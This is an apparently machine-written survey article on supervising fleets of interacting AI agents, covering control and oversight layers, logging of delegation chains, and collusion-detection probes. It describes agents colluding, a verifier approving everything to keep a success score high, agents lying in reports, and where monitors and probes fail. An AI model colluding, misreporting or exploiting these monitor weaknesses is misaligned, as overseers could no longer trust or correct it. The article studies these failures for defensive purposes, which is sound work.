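# Oversight architectures for fleets of interacting AI agents

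## Why supervising each agent separately is not enough

An oversight architecture for a fleet of AI agents is a combination of software, AI models and people that monitors many agents and restrains them when something goes wrong. People once put questions to a single chatbot, but an organisation may now run thousands of agents at the same time, which hand work to one another and write to the same files. Many common safeguards examine one agent at a time. Some harms come from how agents interact, and checking any single agent does not reveal them.

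### Agents, fleets and supervisors

An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions to complete a task. It is usually a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with memory and with tools that let it query a database, send an email, browse the web or run code. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) contrasts agents with older workflow software, which calls a fixed series of services. An agent preparing a quarterly report might read the customer database, open the accounts, look up a competitor's prices and email the result. It may take a different route the next time it is given the same task, because the model chooses each step only when it gets there.

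An agent's *execution path* is the ordered record of the steps it has taken on a task. Kaptein and colleagues write each step as a triple: its type, its input and its output. A step can be a call to a language model, whose output nobody can fully predict, a call to a tool, or a delegation to another agent, which then produces its own path. The delegating agent's path records the request and the answer, but the other agent's path records the work in between. Paths range from a handful of steps to thousands, and the meaning of a step depends on the steps before it. Reading a database or sending an email is harmless on its own, but reading a confidential database and then emailing an outsider may be a leak.

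A *fleet* is many agents that run at the same time and affect one another through messages, delegation or shared resources such as a common folder. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025), fleets are hard to manage partly because their members may hold private information, work for different owners, and adjust their behaviour to what the others do. The *supervisor* is the software, AI model, person or combination of these that watches and restrains the fleet.

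Large numbers of agents already run side by side inside AI companies. Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, includes measures of how well the company oversees its own agents. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports the post's main figure, which is that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Agents on unrelated tasks may never affect each other, so the number running at once is not quite the size of a fleet.

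People cannot read everything that agents produce at this scale. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring the pipelines in which the agents run. Anthropic is probably an extreme case, but OpenAI also describes its researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once.

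### Oversight and control

Writers on AI often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how management scholars and AI researchers use the two words and proposed a distinction. Control is operational and prevents or changes an action before or while it happens. Oversight works at the level of policy and governance, or takes place afterward, when someone reviews the action, repairs the damage and holds somebody to account. They use "supervision" for both.

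Anthropic's platform uses both control and oversight. For control, according to Raj, an online monitor checks every action an agent proposes before it executes, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or more than 21,000 actions. For oversight, an offline system reviews the agents' activity afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and sends about 50 of the most pressing cases to people, so humans do very little of the oversight. These figures don't include the most useful one, the rate at which harmful actions got past both systems.

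The line between control and oversight depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can describe the same equipment as an automated line with a separate overseer, or as one system that includes a person. The distinction matters more when the aim is prevention. An anomaly detector that alerts an engineer prevents nothing unless the engineer can intervene in time. Control also requires someone to define beforehand what is not allowed, or to judge it on the spot. This is often feasible for a single agent with a narrow job, but in a fleet, the thing to forbid may be a combination of individually acceptable actions by different agents.

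### A breach that neither record contains

Kaptein and colleagues illustrate this with a brief hypothetical case about a bank. The version below adds some invented details.

A bank is advising on the unannounced takeover of a chemicals company, while traders elsewhere in the bank buy and sell shares. An information barrier separates the two sides, because anyone who knew about both the deal and the bank's trading could abuse that knowledge. The bank runs an advisory agent on one side of the barrier and a trading agent on the other.

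1. The advisory agent opens the file on the pending takeover. Its job is to prepare documents for the deal, and its permissions cover the file.
2. It needs some market background, so it delegates. It asks the trading agent for a summary of recent activity in the chemicals sector. The request does not mention a deal, and the two agents have permission to pass each other work.
3. The trading agent queries the trading desk's records, as its permissions allow, and writes the summary.
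4. The summary goes back to the advisory agent. It includes the desk's own recent positions in several chemicals companies, among them the one in the deal file.

The advisory agent now holds trading-side information next to the deal file. That is the combination the barrier exists to prevent, and anything the agent writes from here on can draw on both. A reviewer who goes looking for the breach finds its traces in two places:

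| Event | Advisory agent's path | Trading agent's path |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the deal file | present | absent |
| Request for a sector summary | present | present |
| Query of the trading desk's records | absent | present |
| The finished summary | present, without its sources | present |

A reviewer who sees only the advisory agent's path finds a permitted read, a harmless request and a market summary of unknown origin. The trading agent's path contains a reasonable request, a permitted query and an answer, but nothing to indicate that the requester had a confidential deal open. A reviewer can detect the breach only by comparing the two paths and knowing which data belong on each side of the barrier.

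The advisory agent's path names the agent it asked, so a reviewer who knows that this agent works for the trading desk could guess the rest. But the reviewer would have to get that knowledge from outside the path. The bank could also prevent the problem by forbidding all contact between the two agents, but that would also block every harmless request between them.

The usual safeguards do not help much either. A standing instruction to the advisory agent never to mix the two kinds of information makes a breach less likely but cannot prevent one, and the agent may not recognise the summary as trading-desk material. Access permissions allow every step. A content filter, which scans individual messages for things like personal data, would not flag a table of share positions. If the bank requires human approval for delegations, the approver sees a routine question about the chemicals sector,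 probably in a queue with many others. A rule in the policy layer that checks a shared record of which agents have read which data would catch the breach.

### Failures that belong to a population

The bank's agents did not conspire or make a mistake. Three other kinds of failure can also happen only with more than one agent, and each causes harm in a different way.

*Collusion* is coordination among agents against the interests of the people who deploy them. It can arise without a deliberate plan. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a proposed addition to guidance from the software-security foundation OWASP, describes a team in which an executor does the work and a verifier checks it. The team is scored on how many tasks succeed, and the verifier starts accepting whatever the executor submits because that keeps the success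 rate high. Each approval looks normal on its own, so a supervisor has to compare many approvals with the actual quality of the work to detect the problematic pattern.

In *miscoordination*, agents fail because their actions do not fit together, even though their aims do not conflict. Two of Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's scenarios fit this description, though they do not use the term as a category. In one, a planner, the agent that breaks a goal into subtasks, passes on a subtask so vague that the executor tries actions its tools do not support. In the other, the goal shifts a little at each handover until the last agent competently completes a task that nobody asked for. If a supervisor checks each agent against the instruction it received, every agent in that chain may pass. To detect the shift, the supervisor would have to compare the final action with the first instruction, several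 delegations earlier.

A *cascade* is the spread of an error or an attacker's influence from agent to agent. In another of Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's scenarios, an executor invents a nonexistent software function, and the verifier approves it because the executor has been reliable. Agents that build on the result then inherit the mistake. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues expect leaks of private data and malicious instructions to spread the same way, with connections between agents amplifying what began as a local fault. The harm from one bad output therefore depends on how many agents read and trust it, which is a property of the network rather than of the agent that went wrong.

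These are mostly scenarios written to illustrate a type of threat. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say they set out to describe dangers that the structure of multi-agent systems makes possible but that few people have yet observed. Real cases have begun to occur, including the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Ghaffary mentions the break-in in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* as OpenAI's reason for pausing some of its training.

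### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional". In their words, "Individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems." They trace this to several sources: agents know different things, as in the bank example; networks amplify small disturbances; a composed system can behave like an agent in its own right; and the shared state that lets agents cooperate also gives attackers a way in.

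The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, makes a milder claim. Its *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a description of work it wants to fund, treats collusion and cascading failures as risks of whole populations of agents. But it warns only that methods designed for individual agents "may not straightforwardly scale" to large numbers of them, which leaves open the possibility that some will.

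The stronger claim is only that safe agents can form unsafe combinations, so a single coherent example, such as the bank, is enough to establish it. Examples cannot show how often this happens in real fleets. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also make the bolder claim that even an observer who can read every message may be unable to tell harmful coordination from ordinary interaction. If they are right, comparing the records side by side, which worked in the bank example, will sometimes fail.

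Checks on individual agents still help. Kaptein and colleagues, who argue for fleet-wide rules, call the existing safeguards useful but incomplete and recommend that organisations keep all of them. Instructions make violations rarer, and permissions remove whole classes of action. Some population failures can even be stopped at a single agent. A verifier that ran the executor's code would have found the missing function and ended the cascade where it began. Fleet-wide supervision also needs good records of each agent, since otherwise there is nothing to compare. The case Kaptein and colleagues make for fleet-wide rules rests on argument, with no experiment, and at least two of them work at Kyvvu, a company developing a product of the kind they recommend. However, at least one large developer, Anthropic, seems to have reached a similar view. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports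 that Anthropic designed its monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

A supervisor that can do this for a whole fleet has four layers. The sensing layer records what agents do and turns it into signals, and the reasoning layer interprets the signals to determine whether something is wrong and which agent caused it. The policy layer holds explicit rules, outside the agents, against which the supervisor checks proposed actions. The acting layer blocks, slows, isolates, penalises or stops agents. Designs for these layers can depend on two assumptions that need testing. The first is that supervised agents do not change their behaviour in response to supervision (a fixed opponent). The second is that a rule, threshold or trained monitor can be set once and left unrevised as the agents change (a static defence).

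## The hierarchy: how layers of supervision fit together

The four layers of a supervisor work as a feedback loop, like a thermostat that measures the temperature, compares it with a setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again to check the result. For example, a supervisor records that an agent has sent 400 emails in an hour, works out whether that is a problem, slows the agent down if it is, and then checks whether the emails have stopped. Without that last check, nobody would know whether the intervention worked. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes computer defence as a similar loop with an added learning stage, in which the defending system updates its picture of the threat after each response.

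*Hierarchical Control*, part of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, calls it a bad design to have one reasoning system receive all of a robot's information and issue all its commands. The design is too slow, and it forces careful reasoning about distant goals into the same process as split-second reactions like avoiding an obstacle. The obvious design for a fleet has the same structure, with all the records going to one reasoning system that issues all the orders.

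### Loops stacked on loops

Poole and Mackworth's alternative is a stack of controllers in which each layer treats everything beneath it as a body to observe and control. Lower layers run faster and plan less far ahead. At each moment, a layer uses its memory, the reports from below and the commands from above to update its memory, send commands to the layer below and send a simpler report to the layer above.

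Their example is a delivery robot with a list of rooms to visit. The top layer looks up the coordinates of the next room and passes them down with a time limit of 200 steps. The middle layer steers towards the coordinates and turns left whenever a whisker on the front of the robot touches something. The bottom layer turns the wheels. The top layer gets no information about the obstacles, only a report of whether the robot arrived. Each layer is simple, but in their simulation the robot gets past two obstacles it had no map of.

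In a fleet, the bottom controller might check the actions of a single agent, the next might watch a group of agents, and people at the top might set the rules. The simplified reports make this manageable, but they lose information. In the textbook's code, the robot's top layer moves on to the next room when the time runs out, whether or not the robot reached the last one. A fleet supervisor that receives only "task finished" or "task not finished" has the same weakness, so the designer has to decide in advance which details the lower layers must report.

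### What MAPE-K and AICA add

Software engineers have their own version of the loop, called MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, over shared knowledge). Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems*, credits it to IBM in 2005. MAPE-K divides a system into a managed part, which does the work users want, and a managing part, which watches and adjusts the managed part. Engineers can therefore revise the managing part without rewriting the managed one.

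MAPE-K also gives all four functions a common store of knowledge, including an up-to-date model of the managed system, whereas the delivery robot's layers have only their own memories. For a fleet, the common store is the natural place to keep shared governance state, such as the record of which agents have read which data.

According to Mahdavi Hezavehi, engineers use MAPE-K widely for software that adapts itself, so it has a longer practical record than the newer designs below. The essay also describes how the loop can go wrong when an adjustment that serves one goal harms another. For example, a system may add a service provider to stay available and so raise its costs. If this happens repeatedly, the losses add up and the system drifts from its other goals. A fleet supervisor that isolates an agent at every small alarm could similarly harm the work it is supposed to protect.

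A NATO research group addressed a harder case, in which the upper levels may be out of reach. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes software that defends a military vehicle's computers against malware. Ordinary defences send data to analysts at a central site, but an enemy can jam the radio. AICA therefore puts a complete loop inside the vehicle, along with functions for learning and for working with other defence agents. A human controller can watch and redirect the agent when the connection allows it. Otherwise, the agent works within preset limits. It may delete or quarantine software only under its rules of engagement, and only on the computer where it resides.

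AICA also breaks "execute" into smaller steps. After starting an action, the agent monitors whether the action is running properly and having the intended effect, and adjusts it if not.

Kott and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which infected maintenance equipment puts malware on a parked vehicle. The malware starts scanning the vehicle's network for other systems, and the local defence agent notices the scan and warns its counterparts. The malware then gets into a second system and changes a configuration file, which the agent there reports. An agent at the command centre notices that alerts are becoming more frequent and sends queries to the vehicle. By then the agent guarding the radio, already warned, is refusing any configuration change without special privileges, and the malware fails to take over a radio channel. The local agents take all the quick protective steps, while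 the command centre detects the rise in alerts, which only it can see.

The group knew of no existing agent with these abilities when it wrote, and it describes the architecture as an initial assumption.

### A check between planning and execution

In MAPE-K, the plan goes straight to execution. This is reasonable if the planner follows fixed rules that an engineer can inspect, but less so if the planner is a language model, because the component most likely to make a strange mistake or follow a malicious instruction then also controls what gets executed.

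Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes a design called AAM/5C that puts a separate validation step between the two. Goujon, an architect at IBM France, argues that no rule can be guaranteed against a planner that can also execute. The design therefore splits an action into stages and gives them to different components:

1. A language model proposes an action, for example cutting off a server with a newly discovered security hole.
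2. A policy engine, which is ordinary rule-following software, approves or refuses the proposal and signs a record of its decision.
3. Another component issues a token for that one action. The token is valid for a limited time and is tied cryptographically to the signed decision.
4. A checkpoint in front of the server verifies the token, logs the action and lets it through. Without a valid token, nothing happens.

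A plan that several agents negotiate is still a proposal and must go through all of these steps, because the agents might all agree on something the rules forbid, or an attacker might control one of them.

Goujon traces the checkpoint to a 1972 security design and acknowledges that existing systems already separate deciding from enforcing. The guarantee holds only if every route to every resource has a working checkpoint, the cryptographic keys are safe, and the action carried out is the one the checkpoint verified. Even then, an attacker who controls a data source can get a bad action approved by feeding the policy engine false information, even if the engine works correctly. Actions that pass individually can also conflict with each other, which is why AAM/5C keeps a second loop in which agents coordinate among themselves.

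Goujon's book has not been peer reviewed and reports no empirical results. Its figure of 500 milliseconds for deciding, issuing and verifying is a target.

### How far behind each level runs

A fleet of 1,000 agents that each take an action every ten seconds takes 100 actions a second. The table shows how many actions the fleet takes before each of three kinds of supervisor can respond.

| Supervisor | Fleet's actions in the meantime | One agent's actions in the meantime |
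|---|---|---|
| Check before every action | 0 | 0 |
| Software that reads summaries once a minute | up to 6,000 | up to 6 |
| Person who answers in 30 minutes | 180,000 | 180 |

The check examines everything before it goes through, so every agent has to wait for it. If it took Goujon's 500 milliseconds, each agent would work about 5% more slowly and nearly 50 checks would be in progress at any moment. Half a second is enough to apply a rule or look up a fact, but not to review a day of correspondence between agents. The check should therefore handle decisions that are quick to make and harmful to get wrong, like whether an agent may delete a database or send a file to an outsider, because a supervisor that notices a minute later can only help with the clean-up.

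The software that reads summaries can look for problems that aren't visible in any single action, such as an error spreading from agent to agent or a verifier that has begun to approve everything. It is useful when harm builds up over many actions and somebody can still reverse the early ones.

A person who takes half an hour to reach a decision can't approve routine actions, but can be more useful in two other ways. The first is to review suspicious cases while the software suspends the agents involved. If it suspends 20 agents, it holds back about 3,600 actions during the review, and the other 980 agents carry on. If the suspicion was wrong, the 20 agents lose half an hour of work. The second is to change the rules that the fast check applies, so that one decision governs millions of later actions. Li and Zhu recommend a similar division for computer defence, with software handling routine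 cases and people getting the ambiguous or high-impact ones.

Lower levels also reduce the number of cases to what people can handle. This imaginary fleet takes 8.6 million actions a day. If its check blocked one in 47,000, as Anthropic's did in August, it would block about 180 a day. A small team could read all of those, although human review has limits and the blocked actions reveal little about harmful ones that got through. Anthropic's system is already organized roughly this way, and it is the only one of these arrangements known to be running on thousands of language-model agents.

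### Central, hierarchical and decentralised supervision

A hierarchy is a compromise between two simpler arrangements, and Kott and colleagues describe both. In the centralised version, a master agent receives all the data and commands the others. If the master fails, the defence fails too, unless another agent is a full copy that can take over. The decentralised version has no master. Agents that lose contact can keep protecting their own part of the system, but communication and joint decisions become more complicated.

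*Distributed Team Orchestration via Supervisor Networks* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models a decentralised version mathematically. Teams of agents compete in a repeated game, and each supervisor receives reports from only some of the teams. It estimates what the other teams are doing by averaging the estimates of neighbouring supervisors, then passes these estimates to its own teams. These supervisors mainly supply information and cannot block an action, so the model covers only part of what a fleet supervisor does.

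The paper proves that every supervisor's estimates eventually match those of a supervisor who received all the reports, provided that each team reports to someone and information can eventually travel between any two supervisors. This takes longer when there are more supervisors or they communicate less often. The guaranteed speed is too slow to be useful in practice. With eight supervisors in constant contact, the part of the error bound that depends on the network shrinks by less than a billionth per round. But the paper's simulation with eight supervisors and 15 teams still settled close to the predicted equilibrium, so the guarantee is probably far too pessimistic.

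In the simulations, some teams also lie about their actions. Supervisors check reports at random and count the failures. In the main simulation, they check half the time, a check gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, and dishonest teams lie half the time. An honest team should fail a check in about 2.5% of rounds and a dishonest one in about 25%. After 50 rounds, the supervisors stop trusting any team with a failure rate above 10%, which separates the two groups well. But the dishonest teams lie at a constant rate and never adjust to the checks.

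Supervisors are always honest in this model, so it cannot show how a network copes with a corrupted one. The network would probably cope badly, because in the standard simulation each team reports to a single supervisor. If that supervisor lied, nobody else would have first-hand reports to contradict it, and the averaging would spread its false estimates to everyone else. Having each team report to several supervisors would help, but it would add more traffic and checking.

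| | Central | Hierarchical | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The whole fleet, if one place can process the data | Detail at the bottom, summaries at the top | Own agents directly, the others second-hand |
| Delay | Every case goes to the centre | Short for local cases, longer for those that go up | Short for local cases, long for a view of the whole fleet |
| Single point of failure | The centre | The top, and each middle supervisor for its own branch | None, if the others can cover the gap |
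| A corrupted supervisor | Can hide or order anything | Can hide or order anything in its own branch | Controls few agents but can mislead its neighbours |

The bank example from the previous section illustrates the first row. A central supervisor could compare the advisory agent's path with the trading agent's and find the breach. In a hierarchy with one supervisor on each side of the information barrier, neither would find it alone. Their common superior could, but only if the summaries listed the data each agent had read. Decentralised supervisors would have to exchange the same lists.

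None of the three arrangements solves the problem of corruption. AAM/5C is designed to reduce it by dividing the power to act, so that most components can do little damage alone. The policy engine is the exception, because someone who controlled it could expand every agent's permissions.

### When the controller can change itself

A supervisor may be an AI model that adjusts its methods while running, which creates a problem familiar to control engineers. If a supervisor slows the fleet down when errors rise and releases it when they fall, reacting too late or too often can make the swings worse. Engineers call a feedback loop stable if it returns to its target after a disturbance, and they can often prove that a loop with a simple controller is stable.

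Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, examine what happens to such proofs when an AI component can change the controller while it is running. They separate autonomy, which means working without outside help, from agency, which means being able to change how one works. A thermostat has the first and not the second. They define five levels of agency, each of which includes the ones before:

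1. The component follows a fixed rule.
2. It adjusts its own settings and builds up a memory.
3. It chooses among strategies or tools that its designers supplied.
4. It rearranges its own workflow, for example by adding a planning step.
5. It changes its goals or designs new ways of working.

A level 2 supervisor might adjust its own alarm threshold. A level 3 supervisor might choose between slowing an agent and isolating it, and a level 5 supervisor might revise what counts as a violation.

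The proof starts with a measure of how far the system is from its target, and with the rate at which that distance shrinks when the controller stays fixed. Every freedom uses up some of that rate. Fast adaptation costs something, and so do delays, because the controller acts on old information. A switch of strategy can make the distance jump, so the system needs time to recover before the next one. Workflow changes and goal changes have costs of their own. If the costs add up to less than the original rate, the system is certain to settle. The authors call this a stability budget, and they simulated two cases:

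| Per second | Cautious controller | Restless controller |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of recovery | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| What remains | +0.217 | −4.662 |

Both controllers use the same two strategies, each of which is stable on its own. The cautious one switches between them every 4 seconds on average, with a delay of 0.03 seconds, and the system settles. The restless one switches every 0.4 seconds, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, and the system becomes unstable. By the same formula, raising the cautious controller's delay to just 0.12 seconds would use up the rest of its budget. A system that exceeds its budget is no longer guaranteed to settle, though it still may.

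The argument weakens at each level because the proof needs more facts about the component. At level 1, the designers have a single rule to analyse. By level 3, they have to know how much harm a switch between any two strategies can do and how often switches will happen. At level 5, the component can change its goals, so the designers have to limit in advance which goals it may adopt and how quickly it may change them. Eslami and Yu concede that these quantities may be hard to establish for a language model, and the table cannot be filled in without them.

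In a fleet, different agents control the different costs, so no agent can check the budget alone. Eslami and Yu suggest that the agents share a budget or that a supervisor regulate them jointly, but they leave the multi-agent case to future work. Their simulations cover small systems described by two variables, and neither these nor the simulations of Zhu and colleagues include a language model. AICA and AAM/5C are only designs in the documents that define them. Stability also does not ensure safety, since a fleet can settle into harmful behavior.

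Eslami and Yu's remedy for overly frequent switching, which is easy to apply to a fleet, is to give the supervisor two thresholds instead of one. For example, the supervisor could isolate an agent when its error rate reaches 5% and release it only when the rate falls below 2%. Eslami and Yu prove that this gap guarantees a minimum time between switches, provided there is a limit to how fast the measured quantity can change. Their budget also supports keeping the fast, lower layers of a hierarchy at level 1 and leaving discretion to the slower layers above, where there is more time to notice a mistake. The drawback is that a fast check then stays the same until someone above it changes it, even if the agents have learned to get around it.

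## Sensing: what a supervisor can see of a fleet

A supervisor can judge only what has been recorded. In the bank example, a reviewer needed both agents' paths and a list of the data each agent had read, which many single-agent logs would have left out. The sensing layer has to collect this information and compare agents to find signals that no individual record contains.

### What to record

| Record | Question it answers |
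|---|---|
| Verified identity of the agent | Which agent did this, and who owns it? |
| Tool calls, with inputs and results | What did the agent do? |
| Data read | What could have found its way into the agent's later output? |
| Messages | What did the agents tell each other? |
| Delegations | Who asked for this work, and with what permissions? |
| Task identifier | Which other steps belong to the same job? |

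*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a format for recording requests between agents. Each record includes the time, both agents' identities, the permissions used and the outcome. It also includes separate numbers for the whole task, the current step and the step that requested it. The task number stays the same through every handover, so a supervisor can retrieve everything that followed from a single request. The format has no field for the data an agent reads, so it would not have exposed the bank's breach. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of security for multi-agent systems, recommends recording every decision, plan, action and message with its context, in a log that people can add to but not edit.

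An agent's identity is hard to establish. According to *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026), current protocols for communication between agents lack verified identity, and agents report their own quality, which gives them a reason to exaggerate it to attract work. A name an agent gives itself is also weak evidence of its identity.

One remedy is to keep the records outside the agent. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) propose placing a small program, called a sidecar, next to each agent. Every request, message and outside call goes through the sidecar, whether or not the agent cooperates. They argue that defences inside an agent can't track data once the agent passes it on.

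Even a complete log of steps in time order may not show how data moved. It might record that an agent read a file and later wrote a report, but not whether the report used the file. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that converts such logs into graphs, linking each tool call to its input and output data. This helps when data passes from tool to tool. But if a language model read two files before writing the report, the graph can only establish that either file might have influenced the report.

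### A chain with a missing link

Suppose a shop employee asks a planning agent to settle a complaint about a late parcel. The work passes through three agents, and every record carries the same task number.

| Step | Requested by | From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Employee | Planning agent | Settle the complaint |
| 2 | Step 1 | Planning agent | Records agent | Have the order details sent to the courier |
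| 3 | Step 2 | Records agent | Mail agent | Send the attached customer file to the courier |
| 4 | Step 3 | Mail agent | Courier | Email with the customer file |

The file contains the customer's bank details, which the courier should not have. With all four records, a reviewer can see that the planning agent asked for the order details and the records agent attached the whole file.

If the record of step 2 is missing, the reviewer can still find the other three records by their task number, and knows there is a gap because the record of step 3 lists step 2 as its origin. But the reviewer cannot tell whether the planning agent asked for the order details or for the whole file, and so cannot tell which agent made the mistake.

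If the records agent had also given step 3 a new task number, the email would look like a separate job. If the agent was handling 30 requests at the time, any of them could have led to the email, and the reviewer would have little besides the timing to tell which one did.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that existing permission systems typically discard the chain of delegations by design, keeping only the most recent caller. The mail agent's request would then appear to come from the records agent alone, which may have permission to send customer files to outsiders even if the planning agent does not. Under Tallam's rule, an agent may use only the permissions that everyone earlier in the chain also holds. Checking this requires the full chain, so Tallam includes it in every record and has each delegator sign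 its own link.

Few systems seem to get this far. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' work, found that systems often record sources or tool calls but do little to connect the records of different agents. None of the benchmarks it catalogued tests the complete chain.

### Who talks to whom

A supervisor can turn records of messages and delegations into a graph in which each agent is a point and each exchange is a line. The graph might show a new line between two agents that have no reason to communicate, or a single agent whose output hundreds of others use. It can also show a reviewing agent that approves everything from one other agent. The supervisor needs a baseline to know which of these patterns are unusual, but baselines are less reliable when behaviour drifts.

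The graph also shows which agents could have influenced which others. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion as harmful action by agents that have communicated, whether directly, through intermediaries or by observing each other's actions. Two agents with no path between them cannot have colluded in this sense. In the parcel example, the planning agent and the mail agent never exchange a message, but a path connects them through the records agent.

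That inference requires a complete graph. If one agent writes to a shared file and another reads it, the graph needs a line between them. Even a complete graph only shows which agents had the opportunity to collude, because two colluding agents can exchange the same number of messages as two agents working on an honest project.

### Dependence without messages

Agents can also coordinate without sending each other anything. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested for this with a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see each other's guesses and do not know the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they do better if they take different roles.

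Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. A third of the groups got only the rules. In another third, each agent also got a persona, with an occupation and personality traits. In the rest, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might do.

The main test asks whether the group as a whole is more predictable than its members would suggest. It uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If V is the group's error and X₁ to X₁₀ are the agents' guesses, the score is:

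S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the ten separate predictions added together. In a simpler case, if two agents each pick 0 or 1 at random, neither choice alone reveals whether the sum will be odd, but the two together do. Riedl compared the real scores with scores from shuffled data, in which any such pattern should disappear.

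Riedl found very strong evidence of joint structure when pooling all the groups (p < 10⁻¹⁶). But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the 5% significance level, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The test can therefore show that groups of this kind tend to develop joint structure, but it can't reliably identify which ones have. A supervisor would need many comparable runs to use the result.

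A second test measured how well the guesses of three agents jointly predicted the group's next error. On average, the guesses were jointly predictive only in groups whose agents were told to think about the other agents. A small change in the prompt altered how the agents coordinated, but the three kinds of group did not differ significantly in how often they won.

Neither test would make a good alarm for collusion. The first subtracts shared information once for each agent, so ten agents that always made the same guess would get a negative score, and ten pricing agents that raised their prices in step would look uncoordinated. Riedl's agents also had no harmful plan. They depended on each other because they all responded to the same feedback, and agents that share a model or a news source may also depend on each other. Riedl used only one task and says more work is needed to establish how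 general the results are. Still, tests of this kind need only the agents' outward behaviour, which is sometimes all a supervisor has.

### Looking inside the models

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect something about the model from those numbers, such as whether it is lying. Rose and colleagues attached a probe to every agent in a group and combined the results to look for collusion.

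They trained the probes on committees of four agents that discuss a case and vote between two options. Each of the 50 cases, from fields such as medicine and finance, ran twice, once with four honest agents and once with two agents instructed to steer the vote towards the worse option. Those two could plan beforehand in a private channel. The probes learned to distinguish colluders from honest agents by their activations, and gave each agent a score. The researchers tried five ways of judging the whole group. One takes the highest score, and another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

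Most of the results are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes reached 1.00 on committee cases from fields they had not been trained on. They did about as well on a blackjack task in which one player secretly signals the card count to another through ordinary table talk. The best method for each of the four models scored 0.99 to 1.00, whereas Claude Sonnet, reading the transcripts with some examples, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

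The methods did less well in new situations, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. When the researchers set the alarm so that only 1% of honest runs would trigger it, the best method caught 38% of the colluding runs. If a fleet completed 10,000 group tasks a day and ten of them involved collusion, a monitor like this would catch about four and raise about 100 false alarms. The 1% is a rough figure because the test had only about 36 honest runs.

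The probes also performed poorly on collusion that nobody had asked for. In another experiment, pairs of agents approved each other's work even though a software bug prevented them from checking it. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. The agents stated the collusion in only 2 of 229 cases, so reading the transcripts would have revealed little. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of these agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded.

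Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, question what the high scores mean. In the committee runs, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well just by detecting the instruction. Their larger benchmark has 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, and includes agents that receive the instruction but refuse it. A probe built with Rose and colleagues' method distinguished colluders from refusers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46.

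They then trained two better probes. They trained the first on agents instructed to collude, and included those that refused among the honest examples. They trained the second on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen whether to collude.

| Committee task | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, colluders against refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
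| The same, after removing the instruction from the text the model processes | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Attempts caught before the vote, at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% in the best version |

The first probe relied mostly on the instruction. The second picked up some of the agent's own decision but missed more than half of the attempts. Removing the instruction also gives a probe unfamiliar input, which may explain part of the drop.

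Probes can detect more than instructions to collude. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into some agents without mentioning it in any prompt, and the first probe separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the alarm threshold used in the earlier tests, it also flagged 21% to 28% of honest groups.

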